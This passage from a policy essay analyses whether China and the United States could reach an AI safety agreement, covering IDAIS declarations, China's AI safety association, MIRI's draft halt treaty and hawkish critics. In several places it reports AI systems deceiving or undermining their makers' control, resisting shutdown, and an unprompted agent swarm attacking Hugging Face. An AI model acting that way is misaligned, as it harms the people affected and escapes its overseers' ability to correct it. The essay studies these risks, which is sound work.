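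Li's suspicion has some basis, because American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the United States would put its own values into AI and "roll those out to the world". The Fudan researchers took this to mean that Washington wanted to use the talks to shape global rules. However, the main American proposal since then has been a channel for incident warnings, which would not slow any Chinese company.

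A second complaint is that American policies do not last beyond a change of president. The best evidence is that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the talks Biden had started in Geneva lapsed. Sun sees more continuity, because the two sides said in Busan, under Trump, that they would keep working together on AI. He takes this as a sign that both American parties see the need for contact. American policy shifted again in June 2026, when Trump issued his own order on AI security. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Americans will keep talking, but that any particular promise may not hold after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

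Nationalist commentators say Washington came to the talks because China was catching up. In July 2026, the *Global Times* wrote that Chinese open-source models were now strong enough to alarm the leading American laboratories. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators also pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries that month. The partnerships cannot be the reason, because the presidents had already agreed in May to hold talks, but the improvement in Chinese models could be. Bessent, by contrast, told Americans that the Chinese wanted to discuss guardrails because they were behind.

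Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, predicted in July that the September summit would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology. He also thought that Trump would stay friendly only until the midterm elections in early November, after which containment of China would become more obvious. In September the two countries agreed on a dialogue and a channel, with no duty to use either, which was close to his forecast. His prediction about the elections has not come true so far, since Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two weeks after the vote and spoke of joint guardrails.

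People who hold these suspicions can still want an agreement. CICIR, where Li works, also published an essay in May warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and arguing that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Distrust mainly affects the kind of agreement Chinese experts would accept. They favour one that treats the two countries as equals and does not depend on American goodwill.

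### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), some Chinese and American scientists have agreed on far stricter limits than either government has proposed. Yao founded IDAIS in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The table draws on IDAIS's own records and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

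| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories asked for | Chinese signatories included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Coordinated research and governance | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines that no developer may cross | Yao, Xue, Zeng, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
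| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, research on verification | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu, Zhipu's chief scientist |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Compulsory testing, red lines that others can verify | Yao, Xue, Fu, a director at a state telecoms institute |
| London, 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Joint prevention by governments, stronger safeguards on models | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

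IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, called for prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. It recommended that governments enforce these limits through national regulation and international cooperation. The Chinese signatories included AI developers whose own work the limits would cover, among them Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

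Such limits would be hard to apply, and the one on deception is an example. In March 2024 the scientists said nobody should build a system that deceives its makers. Sixteen months later, in Shanghai, the group wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. A ban on building deceptive systems would probably have covered models that companies were already selling, and regulators would have had to decide how much deception was too much.

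IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, called for independent audits and for research into ways of checking what developers and governments claim about their AI. To pay for this, the signatories proposed safety and verification funds supported by governments, philanthropists and companies (Fortune, 2024). In Shanghai they went further and asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification, but they had not agreed on a verification method that either country could use immediately.

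By 2026 the signatories were more worried about the near future. In London they warned that within a year, people with little technical skill and no government backing would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. Xiao and Bessent both want cooperation to start with this shared threat.

The Dialogues are mainly Track 2 (unofficial) talks, although the scientists also met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. IDAIS writes that the officials in Beijing, whom it does not name, "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. This is the organisers' own account, and the main Chinese policy texts still set no level of ability at which a company must stop. The published lists for the first four meetings include no serving American official. The American signatories were mostly academics and non-profit staff, with an Anthropic researcher at the Venice and Shanghai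 meetings.

CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. The two institutions have also published reports on the meaning of AI terms, which matters because one Chinese word covers both safety and security. Xiao writes that experts on the two sides share many fears, whatever their politics. But she says that researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry that taking part could make later travel harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

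### China's AI safety association

American officials can usually discuss AI testing with another country through its AI safety institute. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in November 2023. Others followed and formed an international network that at first left China out, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

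CnAISDA's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, mostly supports manufacturers and has little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be to provide administrative help or represent industry.

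The association's name varies with the audience. Its English name lists "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name lists development first and calls the body a "network". Its website was only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it.

The state's role in the association is unclear. Fu Ying, who presented the association in Paris, says it has government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the state's economic planning commission has publicly confirmed this. But nobody has published a document that places the association under a particular ministry or gives it legal powers. The table compares it with the British institute as of mid-2025.

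| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A network of existing institutions | A new government body |
| Staff and money | No staff or budget of its own | More than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year |
| Testing | Leaves it to its members | Tests advanced models itself |
| Main role | Speaks for China abroad and advises the government | Tests models, does research and works with other countries |

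Several members do test AI models. Some of their tests check for dangers that would worry any government, such as a model helping users make dangerous chemicals, and others check for answers that the Party considers harmful to China's image. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used software that the British institute had written.

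CnAISDA had become more active by July 2026, when it held a closed evening meeting at the Shanghai conference for more than 70 people, including members of the American and British delegations. Yao presented his team's work on automated safety tests, and the association described itself as "representing China". An American institute that wanted to compare testing methods would find the right people at CnAISDA. But the association has no evident power to make a company hand over a model or delay its release, so it could not give the US government much assurance about what Chinese companies will do.

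American policy also makes contact harder. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy, one of the founding members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations it considers a security risk. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers points out that it is unclear what researchers may discuss on a subject as technical as AI, and cautious Americans may stay away.

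### How much influence the scholars have

The best-known of these scholars are close to the state. Xue advises the State Council. Fu was a vice minister of foreign affairs before she moved to Tsinghua. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Yao received a public letter from Xi in 2024, though it praised his scientific work and not his warnings. Singer and colleagues explain that policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics.

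One phrase may have passed from scholars to officials. In 2021 a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to be "always under human control". Xi used nearly the same words in his 2023 Initiative and again in 2026. But the State Council had already asked for "controllable" AI in 2017, two years before Fu led the drafting of principles that included the same idea. Officials and scholars borrow from each other, so it is hard to tell who had an idea first.

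Singer and colleagues see another sign of influence in the Politburo's study session of April 2025. Xi spoke mostly about growth, but the official summary also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, give warning and respond to emergencies. Seven months earlier, scientists meeting in Venice had asked for emergency preparedness. The timing is consistent with influence, but governments plan for many kinds of emergencies and may not have needed the suggestion.

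In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee listed deception, resistance to shutdown and self-improving AI among the risks of advanced AI, MIRI reports. The scientists had named similar dangers in Beijing in 2024, but the committee could also have taken the idea from companies around the world, which had by then reported such behaviour in their own models. Chinese scholars have probably helped to make loss of control a respectable subject in official documents. They have had much less success in persuading the state to adopt limits.

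Their closeness to the state also makes them less independent. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and research priorities tend to follow national goals. When Bengio warned that publishing very powerful models could be catastrophic, Fu replied that openness makes problems easier to find. Her view suits Chinese industry, whose companies are among the world's leading publishers of open models. She may well believe it, as many Western researchers do, but it would have been awkward for her to argue the opposite.

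Still, the scholars sometimes depart from the government's position. Zeng's support for a pause goes against national policy. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had yet to set out a clear agenda for the AI talks and had let the Americans shape most of it, which is fairly direct criticism from someone at a leading state university. Scholars seem free to call AI more dangerous than the government does and to criticize how the government prepares for meetings.

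Foreign readers hear from only a few of these scholars and scientists. Yao, Xue, Fu, Xiao, Sun and Zhang Ya-Qin all work at Tsinghua, so if an American report quotes four Chinese experts on AI risk, all four may work there. They write in English and attend international meetings. CISS has started an English-language podcast, *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026), to present Chinese views of AI and relations with the United States. Organisations such as MIRI then choose the most worried statements from this already unusual group. Sceptics such as Chen write mainly for Chinese readers and are easier to overlook.

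A good survey of Chinese experts would correct for this, but the available studies measure other things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) systematically analyses where the two countries' approaches overlap, but does not poll experts. The Fudan researchers cite a 2026 survey in which 57% of American respondents thought that relations had not truly stabilised. The closest measure of Chinese researchers' interest is the number of papers they publish. Concordia AI found that the number published each month on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Catherine Thorbecke's September 2026 column for Jewish World Review. The growth suggests that concern about safety extends well beyond the famous names, though readers can rarely tell from a technical paper what its author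 thinks of the US government.

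## The view that Chinese statements show a binding agreement is within reach

MIRI sees the Chinese statements as good news for anyone who wants a treaty on AI. Joe Rogero, who wrote its memo according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), introduces the quotations as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". He does not go on to argue that China would sign a binding agreement, and the memo is little more than a three-page list. But MIRI campaigns for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and its staff have explained elsewhere why they think governments would accept one. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

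1. Chinese leaders say that people could lose control of AI.
2. No country would gain from a superintelligence that nobody controls, even if it built the system itself.
3. Leaders who understand this will accept limits on their own AI developers if other countries do the same.
4. So Chinese refusal is not the main obstacle. The two governments lack the political will and a way to check compliance.

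The memo supports only the first step. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the next two in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call AI development "a race to suicide" and point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, likewise writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that "no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity".

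A leader's willingness to accept a binding agreement depends heavily on how likely he thinks disaster is. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the true odds are far worse, since nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. That may be right, but a leader who put the risk at 10% might still go ahead, especially if he expected a rival to.

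In his speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi did not say how likely he thinks a loss of control over AI is, and much of the speech suggests that he expects AI to go well. He called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". He could believe this and still worry about losing control, but he would probably have to worry much more before he stopped Chinese companies from building better models.

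### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft agreement that Scher and his colleagues published in November 2025, China and the United States would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, so each could veto any decision, including a surprise inspection of its own sites. A technical body would do the daily work.

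The main limits apply to training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it, and only with techniques on an agreed list |
| Under 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
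| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the maximum. Companies in both countries would therefore have to stop work they were already doing in 2025, which is why Scher and colleagues call their proposal a halt.

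Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because research keeps reducing the computing power needed to train an equally good model. They cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a company could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would once have taken about 240 times as much. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training methods that could evade monitoring, and better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish the rest.

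People could go on using existing models, and companies could keep their data centres. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training limits. The halt would last until scientists had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think that might take decades.

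The draft already needs updating. In August 2025, it said that existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It also said that once models could do a substantial share of AI research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. Models have improved greatly since then, so a treaty that left their use largely unregulated would be riskier now.

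### Other countries and the use of force

The main reward for joining would be access to AI chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

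Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if it was a member. If the United States had credible evidence that China was cheating, it could strike a Chinese data centre and let the council review the decision afterwards. China could do the same to the United States. Both governments would have to promise in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, and it is hard to imagine either signing that clause.

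Yudkowsky and Soares propose the same training limits but a different structure in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Their council would have 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones, and would decide most questions by majority vote. This is closer to what Beijing says it wants, which is for the UN to have the main role and developing countries a larger say. But other countries could outvote China and the United States on their own AI industries, which neither would like.

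Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In one path they sketch, the two presidents would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or elections. The two governments would then set up secure channels, report confidentially on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Limits would come only in the third stage. By late 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the easier steps: the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and an agreement to set up an incident channel.

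### Other advocates of a treaty

Others besides MIRI want a treaty that includes China. The campaign group PauseAI wants "an international pause, enforced by a treaty", as quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. He thinks enforcement is possible because a few companies in "Western countries and like-minded democracies" control the supply of advanced chips. China's partners could use that control against outsiders if China joined, but if it hesitated, the plan would look much like the export controls that Beijing already complains about.

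The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a plan that would probably suit China better. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by about ten years, to 2040. Alexander, who helped write it, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Both countries would let auditors into their data centres and agree on a ceiling on AI capabilities, then raise it together. The forecasters think China might accept partly because it shares American worries and partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Losing the race is a stronger reason than fear of extinction alone, since it could persuade a Chinese leader who thinks the danger is small.

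The *South China Morning Post* published a more modest proposal in 2025 for a treaty that would restrict AI development only when models came close to posing a global threat. Governments that disagree about when that will happen could all sign, because a government that expects no danger would expect no restrictions. But they would need to agree on a test for danger, and a country that was ahead when its models failed the test would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

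In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a "light" framework of shared definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. He agrees with MIRI that self-preservation can lead rivals to cooperate, but does not conclude that they must halt AI development.

### Precedents between rivals

Advocates point to several occasions when rival powers gave up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies and scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues also cite a ban on blinding laser weapons as a case of governments forbidding a technology before it spread. Greminger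 adds cooperation on the ozone layer and infectious disease.

Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft, said in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that the point of such comparisons was "not to say it'll be easy", only that governments had done similar things before. The historical record supports that claim but also contains failures. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. Alexander notes that the last treaty in the START series expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, so the AI Futures Project designed its plan to finish its work before the agreement could collapse.

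Miotti relies on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers low. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they take as a model. MIRI's *The Coalition* is partly about the shortcomings of this comparison.

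The Cold War treaties may also appeal less to Chinese officials than to Americans. An American columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for China. Both China and the United States are members, and any member may request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, so Beijing has accepted in principle that foreigners may inspect its industry.

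### What the memo leaves out

Rogero chose his quotations to make a case. Seven of the twelve entries in the July version come from Chinese officials or from texts the government issued or signed. The other five concern scientists, scholars and their AI safety association, and they contain every mention of extinction and the only call for a pause. MIRI also writes that Xi agreed in 2024 that AI "should not be given control of nuclear weapons". That is somewhat broader than the sentence Xi and Biden affirmed, which was about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

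Rogero has since made the memo more careful. In July he wrote that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". In the October update, MIRI dropped that description and left only Xi's words. It also added a passage from a Chinese standards committee calling for vigilance about whether AI's progress might "exceed human anticipation and control". This is stronger evidence of official concern than another quotation from Zeng Yi would be, though a standards committee cannot commit China to a treaty.

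The memo still omits Zhang Jun's complaint about exclusive technology clubs and, more importantly, Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security, which the Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) included in its first sentence. These objections matter for the third step of the argument because they suggest that China may want more than matching limits in return for its own. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the Chinese officials who came to Geneva in 2024 "were motivated to lift export controls".

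Advocates can reasonably reply that governments normally open a negotiation by asking for more than they need, and that China endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons without getting any concessions on chips. A treaty could also meet part of the demand. Under MIRI's draft, Nvidia could usually sell AI chips to Chinese companies, because China would be a member and inspectors would know where the chips were. The proposal in the *South China Morning Post* would likewise replace American controls with rules "on equal terms". Washington could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment, so China would not get everything, but the two sides would have something to bargain over.

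### Governing AI and halting it

It is harder to infer from Chinese support for "governance" that China would accept a halt. In the 2023 forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a Chinese writer compares this to nuclear policy, where a country that regulates its nuclear power stations has not shown that it is willing to reduce its nuclear weapons. A government could adopt all the laws and monitoring that Xi asked for while its companies trained ever larger models, and Xi seems to want both.

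Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow development is the most direct evidence that Chinese refusal is the main obstacle to an agreement. Advocates could reply that Washington has not offered a mutual halt that each side could verify, so China has never had to accept or reject one. A government might well refuse to slow down on a rival's advice and still agree to stop if the rival stopped too, but the statements in the memo do not show that China would.

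MIRI's own researchers are more cautious than the memo. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper in July, the month of Xi's speech, they still said the political will did not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. On this view, the Chinese statements are mainly evidence that leaders in Beijing might listen. A government that already talks about losing control of AI cannot easily dismiss the subject as science fiction, so the statements give advocates a place to start.

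Even leaders who fully understood the danger would have to agree on which country would end up stronger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like the AI Futures Project's plan because it would give Chinese companies time to catch up and access to American algorithms, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. Beijing, however, would see a treaty that kept the United States well ahead as containment.

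## The view that strategic rivalry rules an agreement out

Some American critics think the question of who would end up stronger is enough to rule out an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

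People who hold this view argue that China and the United States want incompatible world orders, that Beijing would cheat on a treaty while Americans obeyed it, that a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down, and that AI is too general a technology for anyone to count and cap. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and they don't all count against the same kinds of agreement.

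### Incompatible aims and Gray's paradox

Dodge and Hochberg write that after the Cold War, American politicians assumed trade would make China more liberal and were slow to notice that China wanted to change the international order. In their account, Beijing is investing in weapons and technology for purposes that Washington opposes, including an invasion of Taiwan. They argue that neither country will accept real limits on AI because it gives a state more power to shape the world. They also criticise the Trump administration's 2026 defence strategy, which says that a "decent peace" acceptable to China is possible, on the grounds that Washington cannot decide for China what is acceptable.

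This view owes much to Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who advised the Reagan administration on arms control and founded the institute where Dodge works. Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards* set out what he called the Arms Control Paradox. According to a summary on LibraryCat, an online library catalogue, the paradox is that the more two countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in arms control. Bauer writes in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* that countries can get arms control only when they do not need it. Britain and France could easily agree to limit the missiles they aim at each other, but they would gain nothing. China and the United States would gain a great deal from an agreement, but the rivalry that makes war between them possible also makes each want the weapons.

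Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that Americans tend to assume that opponents share their goals and can be persuaded by patient reasoning. This is a reasonable warning for MIRI, which expects Chinese leaders to accept a halt once they understand superintelligence as MIRI does.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had incompatible aims, yet they signed treaties. In May 1972, Richard Nixon ordered the mining of the harbour at Haiphong, where Soviet ships were delivering supplies to North Vietnam. Less than three weeks later, he and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range missiles in Moscow. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) notes that many experts strongly favoured binding treaties when two ideologically opposed superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, when relations were friendlier, many of the same experts came to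 prefer voluntary measures, which were quicker to arrange.

Gray's defenders can answer that the Cold War treaties achieved little when relations were bad. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The START treaty of 1991 brought large cuts, but by then the Cold War was ending, and on Gray's view the two sides no longer needed it. This defence makes the paradox almost impossible to test, because any treaty that works counts as proof that the two sides were already friendly enough to do without it.

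Cause and effect may also be reversed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that seeking restraint can itself "create or reinforce better political relations". That is plausible, but no easier to prove than Gray's thesis.

Whether the paradox applies depends on what kind of disaster the agreement is supposed to prevent. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis as saying that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, it needs a theory of what causes wars. A treaty offers little protection against a government that decides to attack, but both governments want to prevent a war that would start by mistake, however much they dislike each other.

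Gray's paradox therefore applies best to weapons that a state might use on purpose. It gives good reason to doubt that China and the United States will give up AI that helps them fight over Taiwan, but much less reason to doubt that they could cooperate against loss of control, which neither would choose. The Cold War record shows that enemies can make binding agreements. It also suggests that they find it hardest to give up whatever they think would win a war.

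### A treaty that only one side obeys

Dodge and Hochberg write that China favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. Their main evidence about China is that it has kept the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion about what Beijing would do under an AI agreement, but it doesn't establish that China intends to cheat.

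Supporters of this view could have used a better example, the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The convention provided for no routine inspections. A data centre is at least as easy to disguise as a vaccine laboratory, so an AI treaty that relied on trust could fail in the same way.

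But Moscow's violations sometimes had consequences. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. When Russia later breached the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States withdrew in 2019 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). The withdrawal ended the treaty, but it also freed the United States from limits that Russia was ignoring. Even Versailles fits Dodge and Hochberg's argument poorly. They note that the other governments knew what Germany was doing and lacked the will to stop it, so better treaty terms would not have helped, but firmer governments might have.

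How much a country gains by cheating depends on what it can do before the other side finds out. A country needs years to build enough missiles to change the balance of power. With AI, a few secret months might be enough, because AI increasingly helps to build better AI. This makes cheating a more serious objection to an AI treaty than it was to missile treaties. China and the United States should therefore not sign limits that neither can check, and whether they could check them is a separate problem. The risk of cheating is a very weak objection to a channel for incident warnings, since the United States would lose almost nothing if China failed to use it.

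### What a follower gains when the leader slows down

Dodge and Hochberg's second explanation for China's interest in arms control is that China is behind, especially in hardware and in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. China gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Trump has similarly argued that slowing American companies would help China catch up. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

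Whether strategic rivalry rules out an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and an agreement lasts a year.

| Arrangement | Position after a year |
|---|---|
| Only the United States stops | China is six months ahead |
| Both countries stop | The United States is still six months ahead |
| Both may advance, but only to the level the United States has already reached | The two are level |

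If both countries stopped equally, the stop would not help China catch up. China would gain if the United States stopped alone, if China cheated, or if the agreement set a ceiling that the Americans had already reached. Dodge and Hochberg's version of the argument describes China speeding up while others slow down, which is a form of cheating. The critics are right about a ceiling, even if both countries comply with it. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the two countries would raise a common ceiling together, and the United States would lose its lead.

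An equal stop could also weaken the United States' position over time, because China could keep improving its chip industry. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over the main inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years. The halt MIRI proposes might last for decades, so the American advantage in chips could be mostly gone by the end. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better chips, but China could still learn to make the kinds the United States already has.

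Dodge and Hochberg also worry about sharing technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power, and some of the training and equipment ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect WAICO, the organisation China launched in 2026, to spread AI to China and its friends in the same way while calling it governance. This is a good objection to agreements that exchange technology for promises, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that only limits what each country can build.

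The weakest part of this argument is the premise that Beijing is eager for limits. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as "fearmongering". If China mainly wanted its rival to slow down, it should have welcomed the appeal. Leicht and Singer attribute the response partly to China's fierce opposition to containment, and think its position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

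The episode is ambiguous because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep denying chips to China, and Beijing may have been rejecting the whole package. Still, Beijing has not proposed a limit on training in its main policy texts either. It seems to fear that limits would leave it in second place at least as much as it hopes they would slow the United States.

### Talking because the United States is ahead

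Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, agrees that China is interested in talks because it is behind, but he does not conclude that the United States should refuse them. He told CNBC during the May 2026 Beijing summit that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were in the lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

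If Bessent is right, China's interest in a deal is real and more than an attempt to look responsible, because a country that is behind has a reason to want limits on the leader. The deal might still be bad for the United States. China would presumably ask for terms that helped it catch up, such as a common ceiling or easier access to chips, and American negotiators would have to refuse those terms or get something valuable in return.

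If the American lead brings China to the table, as Bessent claims, the United States should get its best terms while that lead is large. Critics of a deal rarely draw this conclusion. In an essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese models are not far behind. Anyone who believes this, or who accepts the half-life that Dodge and Hochberg cite, has a reason to negotiate soon, but the critics would rather use the time to deny China technology.

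Beijing might not accept those terms, though. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it offered to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused because the plan would have stopped its bomb programme first, and it tested a weapon three years later. The missile agreement of 1972 came only after the Soviets had roughly caught up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will likewise reject any AI deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual slowdown.

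The timing argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to wait for a bigger lead before talking, but it does not show that there are terms both governments would sign. A lead large enough to interest China in a deal may also make it fear being locked into second place.

### Amodei's limited slowdown

Amodei accepts much of the argument about Chinese power but wants to slow AI development anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI was beginning to speed up the creation of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking it to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that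 democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

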